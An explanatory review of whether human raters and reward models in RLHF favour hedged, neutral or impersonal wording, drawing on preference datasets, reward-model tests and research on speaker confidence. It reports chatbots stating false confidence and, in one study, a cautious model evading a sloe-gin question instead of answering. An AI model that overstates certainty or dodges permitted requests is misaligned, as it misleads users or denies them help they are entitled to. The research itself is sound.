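# Do Human Raters Systematically Reward Emotionally Muted Language?

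## What counts as muted language, and how raters' choices are measured

Human judgements partly shape how chatbots write. A company shows people two replies to the same message, records which one they prefer, and adjusts its language model to make the preferred kind of text more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who judge the replies are raters, and they may be paid annotators, chatbot users who vote or participants in an experiment. If raters prefer calm, cautious or colourless wording regardless of what a reply tells them, the models may learn to write that way, which could affect much of what people read.

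"Muted language" is an umbrella term for hedging, low emotional intensity, impersonal tone and neutrality on contested questions.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Wait until she's thirteen. A basic phone covers calls home. |
| Hedged | It might be better to wait until she's about thirteen. A basic phone would probably cover calls home. |
| Enthusiastic | Wait until she's thirteen, you'll be so glad you did! A basic phone covers calls home beautifully! |
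| Impersonal | The appropriate age for a first smartphone is thirteen. A basic phone covers calls home. |
| Neutral | Parents disagree about this. Some wait until thirteen to protect a child's sleep, and others buy earlier so that she can keep up with her friends. A basic phone covers calls home. |

Hedges such as "might" or "probably" lower the writer's commitment to a claim, while strengtheners such as "I'm certain" raise it. A plain statement contains neither but still sounds fairly confident, so comparing hedged text with plain text tests something different from comparing it with strengthened text.

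Exclamation marks and "so glad" change the emotional tone, which has a direction (positive or negative) as well as an intensity. "A smartphone at ten is a terrible mistake" is as intense as the enthusiastic version, but negative. The impersonal version doesn't mention the parent or the daughter, so it could be addressed to anyone. The last version is neutral in its advice, recommending neither choice.

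Each feature can occur without the others. "I'm honestly not sure, but I think you'd both be happier waiting, and it's lovely that you're asking" is hedged but also warm and personal. The leaflet sentence has no hedge. A neutral reply can open with sympathy for the parent, and it can be firm, as in "parents disagree about this."

Published measures sometimes combine these features. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of votes on a public chatbot-comparison site, defines "neutral" as "Calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion". This definition covers low emotional intensity and some impersonal tone, but not whether the reply takes a side. *HumT DumT* (2025) introduces a score for human-like tone, which is nearly the opposite of impersonal tone, but the score also counts friendly-sounding text as human-like, so it partly measures warmth. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*,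 Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report one feature described as "neutral, formal tone; avoids inflammatory/partisan language", which combines at least two of the four. The study lists expressions of uncertainty, informal tone and personal opinions as separate features.

### From a choice to a score

A rater reads a prompt with two or more candidate replies and picks one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales that run from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with or without a tie in the middle. Developers often reduce the answer to a binary signal before training, so "clearly better" and "far better" are treated the same. The resulting dataset contains the prompts, the replies and which reply the rater chose. Lambert notes that both replies may be wrong, and that the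 chosen one is only better than the alternative shown.

To turn such choices into numbers, researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each reply a score s. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

If the scores are equal, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 0.25, e^(−0.25) is about 0.779, and 1 / 1.779 is about 0.562, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 56% of the time. A difference of 1 gives 73%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone would call the reply good.

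A reward model is a language model adapted to output one such score for any reply. During training, it scores the chosen and the rejected reply, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen reply scores 0.25 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.58; if it scores 0.25 lower, the penalty is about 0.83. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. Developers then use the reward model to score new text while they train the chatbot.

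That penalty does not depend on why the rater chose a reply. If cheerful replies happened to be the more accurate ones, training will raise the score for cheerfulness as well as accuracy. Movva and colleagues state that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause the raters' choices.

Leaderboards use the same formula to rank chatbots, giving each one a single score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this as close to the formula's original use, which was ranking competitors. Reward modeling is harder because the model must predict scores for replies that no rater has compared.

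### Who the raters were

Most of the evidence comes from five collections, and the people behind them had quite different tasks.

The AI company Anthropic created HH-RLHF, in which "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how US crowdworkers, hired mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply. The researchers largely let workers use their own intuitions about what these words meant. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

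Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they chose, some about their values and some on a topic that divides their community. They rated each of up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

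LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects votes from anyone who visits its free website. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain that a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The designers saw no way to hold so many people to one grading standard, so they asked only for a comparison. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users; Arena now counts more than 82 million votes. Less is known about who votes. Arena's *FAQ* mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but the data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes.

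The Community Alignment dataset was built to address a problem with other collections, which is that replies produced by ordinary sampling tend to resemble one another, so raters can't choose a kind of reply they aren't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) therefore prompted a model to write replies that "represent diverse values" and had 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India pick one of four replies. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them.

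Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from Reddit votes, without asking anyone a question. They collected 385,000 pairs of comments, all written by people, from 18 question-and-answer communities. Because early comments get more votes by being seen by more people, the researchers counted a comment as preferred only if it scored higher than the other and was posted no earlier. The preference label stands for helpfulness, but the votes behind it are not independent, because Reddit scores are public and a high score attracts more votes.

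### What "systematically reward" requires

The win rate of a feature is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the reply that has it. The claim that raters systematically reward muted language requires a win rate above 50%. The advantage must also remain when the replies have the same content and length, and it must recur among different raters in different settings. That recurrence can't be assumed, because when Movva and colleagues compared the same features across HH-RLHF, PRISM, LMArena, Community Alignment and the Reddit data, several of them helped a reply in one collection and hurt it in another.

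Much of what follows uses a method from Movva and colleagues, in which a small neural network reduces the differences between paired replies to a few dozen recurring contrasts and a language model describes them in words. A regression then estimates how much each contrast shifts the predicted win rate, holding the difference in word count constant. Movva and colleagues call the ways in which paired replies differ "measurable" preferences, and the differences that predict raters' choices "expressed" preferences. PRISM's replies come from 21 models and differ a good deal in style and tone. Community Alignment's replies differ more in topic and keep a fairly steady style, so finding no effect of tone there is weak evidence that raters are indifferent to it.

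Win rates have one practical advantage over marks out of ten. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes, 17.1% on average, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Raters' standards rose while their rankings held. The other side of this is that a tone can have a high win rate among replies that many raters would sooner reject altogether, and some analyses, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* among them, leave the "both are bad" votes out. (Whether a quick vote deserves the word "preference" at all is a further doubt.)

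### What can pass for a preference about tone

Length is the easiest confound to spot. Hedges add words, so the hedged advice about the phone is eighteen words long and the plain version is ten. If raters like longer answers, they will rate hedged text somewhat higher for its length, and an analysis that ignores length will understate any penalty for the hedges themselves.

Raters do tend to favour longer answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran Arena, added length and formatting to its Bradley-Terry regression, so that each vote depended on the two models' scores plus a term for each difference in style. It divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 word fragments counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 than between answers of 520 and 500. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and no formatting feature had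 one above 0.031. Under the formula above, a coefficient of 0.249 means that a one-unit advantage on the normalised length scale turns an even match into roughly 56 to 44. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Data Checklist* (2024) also found that, on Reddit, the relative length of two comments by itself provides some of the information that predicts which one is preferred. Kirk and colleagues addressed this problem in advance by instructing PRISM's models to stay within 50 words. Correcting for length afterwards is less precise. As LMSYS concedes, a reply that explains its reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right, so the correction can remove some quality along with the padding.

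Content, and accuracy in particular, is harder to control for. A model may write "I'm not sure" when it has little to offer, and the reply then loses because it lacks content. One contrast that Movva and colleagues tested is "expresses uncertainty or lack of knowledge instead of providing specific information", and a rater who votes against such a reply could be objecting to the uncertainty or to the missing information. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might otherwise dominate the labels. This helps, but answers to the remaining prompts, such as requests for advice about phones, can also be better or worse informed. Arena gives the same warning about its results on emotional tone, since upbeat answers may simply be better answers.

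Differences between models can also look like an effect of tone. Arena reveals models' names only after the vote, which keeps reputation from swaying voters, but a capable model may still have a recognisable manner. If one chatbot is accurate and cheerful and another is less accurate and rather dry, cheerful text will win more of their pooled contests even if no voter cares about cheerfulness. The LMSYS regression reduces this problem by giving each model its own score, so that the style terms explain only what those scores don't. Some of the problem may remain, because a model may be most cheerful on easy questions, which it also answers best. Movva and colleagues adjust for word count but not for which model wrote the reply, so in Arena and PRISM, where many models compete, some of an apparent tone effect may come from other differences between the models.

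Experiments avoid most of these problems. A researcher takes one reply, rewrites it with a hedge or with more warmth, keeps the facts and length the same, and assigns the versions to raters at random. This works well for hedging, emotional intensity and impersonal tone. Neutrality is harder to test this way because the neutral reply to the parent contains no recommendation, and rewording alone can't add one. A rater who prefers "wait until she's thirteen" may want a definite answer, or may just agree with that one. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs another version that recommends buying the phone now and a record of each rater's own view.

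## Hedging in preference datasets and reward models

Hedged replies win slightly less than half of their comparisons in the preference datasets that researchers have searched for hedges, which suggests that raters don't reward every kind of muted language. Reward models penalise hedges much more heavily than raters do, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a right one.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families multiple-choice exam questions. When the models weren't asked about their confidence, about 5% of their answers contained a hedge or a strengthener. When they were asked, six of the nine produced significantly more strengtheners than hedges, and 47% of the strengthened answers were wrong. To find out why the models rarely expressed doubt, the researchers examined a public reward model from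 the OpenAssistant project and the four preference datasets it was trained on.

### Small differences in the datasets

Zhou and colleagues compiled lists of 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners from the chatbots' answers, then measured how often such phrases occur in chosen and rejected texts.

| Feature | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Win rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
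| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The win rates follow from the shares of chosen and rejected texts that contain a hedge, because every comparison has one text of each kind. In 1,000 comparisons, about 45 chosen texts and 50 rejected ones contain a hedge, so a hedged text wins about 45 times out of 95. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so knowing only that a reply contains a hedge predicts the vote barely better than a coin toss.

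In the study's direct comparisons between kinds of text, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Raters would therefore prefer a plain text to a hedged one in about 52 of every 100 comparisons if the 9% is a relative difference, or about 55 if it is a gap in percentage points.

These margins aren't quite consistent with each other. If wording alone produced them, plain text should lead hedged text by roughly 17%, the sum of plain text's lead over strengthened text and strengthened text's lead over hedged text. The comparisons also differ in prompts and content, which may matter as much as the wording.

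Two features of the method probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. Zhou and colleagues report no adjustment for length, and their word list can count phrases that aren't hedges. One of its most common entries, "it is possible", could match "it is possible to freeze the sauce", which expresses no doubt. The researchers refined the lists on chatbots' exam answers until accuracy passed 90%, but those answers read quite differently from summaries or advice. If the hedged replies also had less substance, that would make the penalty look larger than it is.

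It is also unclear how many of these choices came from people. Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on feedback, lists OpenAI's summarisation dataset as explicit rankings from workers on the freelancing site Upwork. Zhou and colleagues also treat the other two datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, as human-annotated, but the latter's name suggests that a machine supplied the texts, the labels or both. The published rates pool all four datasets, so readers can't recalculate them without Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

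### A preference for plain statements

Zhou and colleagues expected raters to prefer strengtheners because chatbots so often overstate their confidence. The datasets showed a slight tendency the other way, and the reward model showed the same tendency much more strongly. To test the model, the researchers gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies based on 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's", and averaged the scores. In a separate experiment, they asked people whether they would rely on an answer that began with each phrase.

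| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

Strengtheners score 3.2 points below plain statements, so the reward model has not simply learned to favour displayed confidence. The last column suggests that strengtheners gain so little because people already treat a plain statement as confident. A reader would use "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" in almost the same way as "It's Nouakchott".

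This also helps explain why chatbots overuse strengtheners when prompted to say how sure they are. A plain statement doesn't express a level of confidence, so they must use either a strengthener or a hedge, and a strengthener scores 2.7 points higher. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the models trained with human feedback produced more strengtheners than hedges, while the base models produced more hedges.

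The size of the reward gap is harder to explain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies means raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but in the datasets they chose it in 52 to 55% of direct comparisons. One likely reason is that the hedge makes up most of a very short reply about a capital city, but only a few words of a typical reply in the training data. The reward model is also old and weak. In later tests on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, it picked the correct one 49.5% of the time.

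### When avoiding a hedged answer makes sense

The reliance figures come from a game in which Zhou and colleagues introduced 25 people in the United States to an imaginary AI agent that answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent for about 90% of the plain and strengthened openings and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones.

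Many of the hedged openings were emphatic, with a statement of doubt followed by "maybe". Milder hedges reduced reliance less. Participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 16% for "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I believe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". With 25 participants, each accounts for four percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the range is wide enough to show that people don't treat every hedge as a warning.

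Looking up a doubtful answer is often the right decision. In further versions of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. If an answer is correct with probability p, relying on it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which beats looking it up only when p is above one half. In the chatbots' exam answers, 53% of the strengthened answers and 32% of the hedged ones were correct. At those rates, relying on a strengthened answer would gain 0.06 points on average, and relying on a hedged one would lose 0.36.

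Participants learned this quickly when the wording was informative. In one version, Marvin's strengtheners always accompanied correct answers and its hedges always accompanied wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, people relied on 99% of the strengthened answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. (The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as likely spammers, which flatters the results a little.)

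Marvin's false confidence harmed participants' decisions for longer than its unnecessary hedging did. When five early answers were correct but hedged, participants made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. When five early answers were wrong but confident, they made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable by then. The participants knew Marvin was a machine, so experiments on human speakers are a better guide to how people judge one another's hedges.

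People's decisions about whether to rely on an answer show how a rater might reasonably treat a hedge, although relying on an answer is different from rating it. If two replies name different capitals and the rater doesn't know which is right, choosing the unhedged reply is sensible, provided that hedges usually accompany errors. If both replies name the same capital and only one is hedged, they are equally likely to be right, and the hedged reply is better if the answer is wrong because it warns the reader. Penalising that hedge teaches a model to drop the warning without making the answer more accurate. Most preference datasets don't show whether raters were using hedges to judge accuracy or penalising the hedges themselves, because the replies differ in content as well as wording.

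### What reward models do with the same answer

Reward models are easier to test in this way, since a researcher can change a few words and compute a new score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each reply from a standard test set for reward models and added a line to each stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy received a random score from 0 to 3 and the other a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the test set marked the reply as good or bad. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers left out a prompt asking for a confidence score.

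This finding is compatible with the preference for plain statements, because the experiment compared high confidence scores only with low ones, not with the same reply without a score. A model that only penalised low confidence would produce the same result. A numerical score at the end of a reply may also have a different effect from "perhaps" in the middle of a sentence.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained the reward model further, so that a good reply scored higher with high confidence and a bad reply scored higher with low confidence. In the other, they left the reward model alone and corrected its scores while training the chatbot. They removed the confidence line, scored the bare reply, and compared that score with a running average of recent scores:

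corrected score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the bare reply and c is the stated confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points, while a reply that scores one point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8. If the below-average reply states a confidence of 0.1 instead, it gains 0.8, which rewards the chatbot for admitting doubt when its answer is poor.

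This correction reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.17 under ordinary training to 0.05 for a version of Llama 3 answering common-sense questions directly. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. On school mathematics, where only about one in ten of the model's direct answers was right, the gap remained at 0.80. The method also assumes that an above-average reward score means a good reply, which is doubtful if the reward model has other biases.

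Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models score verbal hedges on answers known to be right or wrong. They used questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The reward models were the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

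The researchers argue that a competent reward model should rank the four possible replies in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

The models often got the middle of this order wrong. When the correct answer was hedged, they scored it above a plain wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was smallest for the OpenAssistant model, at 9.4 points, and largest for one of the newer models, at 30.6, so the bias in the 2024 results is not limited to an outdated model.

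The benchmark leader, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, penalised hedging heavily. In mathematics, it scored a correct but hedged answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, its penalty for hedging a correct answer hardly depended on whether it could identify that answer unaided. It scored the plain version above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

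On one of four benchmarks, a set of factual questions, a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored hedged wrong answers above unhedged ones 62.6% of the time, which is the desirable direction. It did not favor hedged wrong answers on the other three.

### Removing the penalty from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the reply as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged these vectors for several hundred hedged answers and for the plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling to length one, the result is a direction, p, that roughly represents the presence of a hedge. For any new reply with vector h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

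h′ = h − (p · h)p

The model then computes its score from h′, so it loses most of its ability to use the hedge when scoring the reply but keeps the other information. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. (A negative figure means the hedged answer did slightly better.) Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

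Hedges still had some effect on the corrected models' preferences. The models preferred the plain version of a correct reply on questions they could answer, and the hedged version on questions they got wrong. This is closer to what a developer would want than indifference to hedging.

Removing a direction can also discard useful information if the reward model already connects confidence with accuracy. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to replies and measured how well the label each model preferred correlated with whether the model had identified the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the benchmark leader. For the leader, only a half-strength correction left the correlation intact.

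The study covers questions with checkable answers, and its main comparison uses a single, rather wordy hedge. It didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores for hedging, so the effect on actual replies is unknown. The results establish a strong bias in reward models, but no human raters took part, and they might have been more forgiving when reading the same pairs.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

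For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected human judgements of replies from language models, which they had asked to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions, one to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and another to be authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the replies from 1 to 5, a different group looked for errors, and a third judged how assertive the replies were. The researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 replies for each type of error.

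The crowdworkers and the researchers differed widely on factual errors. The crowdworkers marked errors in 7.1% of the cautious replies, 4.3% of the ordinary ones and 2.2% of the assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6% respectively. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they marked errors least often in the assertive replies, where the researchers found them most often.

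Overall ratings followed a similar pattern. Cautious replies scored lowest, assertive ones scored slightly above ordinary ones, and perceived assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 across all replies. Assertiveness here meant the overall manner of a reply. A model can sound authoritative by giving a recipe without qualification, without writing "I'm certain", so the result is compatible with the small preference for plain over strengthened text.

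The instructions changed the content of the replies as well as the wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. Raters may have given them low marks for saying less. Good replies may also have seemed more assertive because they were good. The researchers who supplied the expert judgements knew what they were testing. Even so, the crowdworkers underestimated errors by about 5 points in cautious replies and 22 points in assertive ones, a difference that shorter replies alone don't easily explain.

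### Hedges that report doubt and hedges that evade

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which matters for all of these findings. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and offered to explain regular gin instead. Hosking and colleagues excluded replies that raters had marked as refusals from their main results, but raters could still have counted a softer evasion as an answer.

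An informative hedge shows the reader how far to trust a particular claim. In the earlier example of a parent asking about a daughter's first phone, "a basic phone will probably cover calls home, but check the reception at her school" answers the question and identifies the doubtful part. Raters have good reason to reject "It's hard to say what is right for any family," even if it sounds honest, because it avoids the question. In a separate analysis, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings more than any other kind of error, including factual mistakes.

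Word lists can't separate these cases. Zhou and colleagues found that the second most common hedge in the chatbots' answers was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which may come before a careful estimate or be given instead of one. The pooled datasets don't label whether a hedge was justified. Analysing HH-RLHF by feature has the same limitation. Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty there for a feature that combines uncertainty with deflection.

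Separating informative hedging from evasion requires replies that answer the question and a record of whether the answers are right. It also takes many questions, because an answer given with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten. Hedges are informative if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. The benchmark questions in Fein and colleagues meet the basic requirements, since every hedged reply gives an answer known to be right or wrong, but the judges were reward models. Leng and colleagues also rule out evasion by using two copies of each reply with the same content, but the copies are labelled for general quality. Hosking and colleagues have the most useful human data here, with human ratings, marked refusals and a checked sample of errors, though their hedged and assertive replies make different claims. None of these studies asked raters to choose between hedged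 and plain versions of the same answer while recording whether it was correct.

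## Hedging and the credibility of human speakers

People tend to think less of a speaker who sounds unsure, but their trust in a claim often drops only slightly when the speaker states how uncertain it is. Much of the apparent conflict between studies of hedged speech comes from treating "I'm not sure" and "there is a 57% chance" as the same thing.

### "Powerless" speech in the courtroom

An early study of this question, *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978), used more than 150 hours of recordings to examine how witnesses spoke in the criminal trials held in Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. One common style, which researchers came to call "powerless", contains many hedges ("I guess", "kind of"), hesitations ("uh", "you know"), intensifiers ("really, really dark") and tag questions ("It was red, wasn't it?"). A "powerful" style has few of these.

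In the best-known experiment, Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) presented the same evidence in a powerful or a powerless style, either on tape or in writing. People generally found the powerful witness more credible. But the powerless version combined hedges such as "I think" with other features, including frequent hesitations such as "uh", which make a witness sound nervous even without hedges. The experiment therefore can't show how much the hedges lowered credibility.

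Later researchers tested the features separately. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) put hedges, hesitations and tag questions into different versions of a persuasive message, and each worsened people's impressions of the speaker. Hosman and Siltanen (2011) found in *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion* that tag questions affected ratings of both the speaker and the message, and that their effect on the speaker's credibility depended on the quality of the arguments.

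*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reports a simulated trial that varied witnesses' use of hedges and hesitations. Witnesses who used few of either seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and both features affected judgements of guilt. This is good evidence for avoiding the combination, but weaker evidence about fluent speakers who hedge. Their speech is closer to written text, which rarely includes hesitations such as "uh".

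### Why confidence persuades

The usual explanation for the penalty is the confidence heuristic, which is the tendency to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in experiments with advisers who predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), people assumed that the more confident adviser was better even when that adviser's record suggested otherwise.

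Relying on a speaker's confidence can be reasonable. Sah and colleagues note that confidence and accuracy often go together, though sometimes only weakly. Several experiments suggest that people stop relying on a speaker's confidence when they learn it is misplaced.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In one, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one uncertainly. The confident witness seemed more credible at first. After participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

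MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explain this by calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Without other evidence, listeners presume that a speaker is well calibrated, so they find confident speakers more credible. Once they can check how often the speaker is right, they judge the speaker's calibration. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed.

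A made-up example shows why one confident mistake can do so much damage to a speaker's credibility. Suppose a listener thinks a witness who sounds certain is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. When they sound certain, careful witnesses are right 95% of the time and bluffers 60% of the time, so the listener should think the statement has about a 78% chance of being true. If it turns out to be false, the listener should suspect a bluffer, because bluffers are wrong eight times as often as careful witnesses (40% against 5%). The chance that the witness is careful falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next confident statement is true falls to 64%. A mistake that began with "I think" would damage the witness's credibility less, since it gives little reason to suspect bluffing.

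Sah and colleagues examined what happens when checking is harder. In their first study, 184 people, most of them students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance to win $100 for good estimates. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always off by two to four ten-pound intervals, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but confident, inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings.

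In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance record when the adviser sounded more confident. Confidence therefore discouraged some of the checking that would have exposed inaccurate advisers. A rater who compares two chatbot answers without looking anything up is in much the same position as these participants.

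Not everyone uses the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to allow certainty. Advisers who made several forecasts also appeared more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if it was lower on average. This is consistent with the calibration account, since listeners can't tell an adviser's strong forecasts from weak ones if the adviser is equally sure of them all.

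### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

"I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" describes the adviser's state of mind. "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" describes the game. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied these separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events such as sports results. The wordings followed this pattern:

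| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | The Cubs will win. | There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win. |
| Unsure adviser | I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win. | I am not sure, but I think there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win. |

Participants judged the unsure advisers less favourably, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, whether it was a percentage, a range of scores, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. In the studies that asked participants to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

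The one exception was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". A lack of numbers can't be the whole reason, because "more likely" did no harm. Perhaps "the Cubs are more likely to win" sounds like a firm statement about the odds, while "the Cubs will probably win" sounds like a prediction the adviser isn't fully committing to. If so, small differences in wording determine whether listeners hear information about the event or a reason to doubt the speaker.

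People may rate advice highly and still ignore it, so Gaertig and Simmons later measured what participants did with it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023) reports 12 preregistered studies in which 17,615 participants made their own forecasts and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. The best guess was the same either way, and participants earned money for accuracy.

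In most of the studies, participants chose between their own forecast and the adviser's. In two, they could revise their forecast, and the researchers calculated the weight they gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

In the ten studies of sports results, adding a range made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's forecast. The effect was in this direction in nine of the ten studies and statistically significant in five. In the one study that measured how much weight participants gave the advice, adding a range raised that weight by about 0.03 to 0.04. On this scale, someone who first says 40 points, sees a forecast of 50 and settles on 43 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. These effects are small, but a general dislike of uncertainty would have made participants less likely to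 follow the forecast.

The researchers suggest two reasons for it. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may be more believable, and a range lets people see when their own forecast is far out. Neither guarantees better decisions, because the benefit of a range didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so a range could also make poor advice more persuasive. In ten of the twelve studies the adviser was a statistical model, so those ten are weaker evidence about how people judge one another.

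### Uncertainty in news about science and statistics

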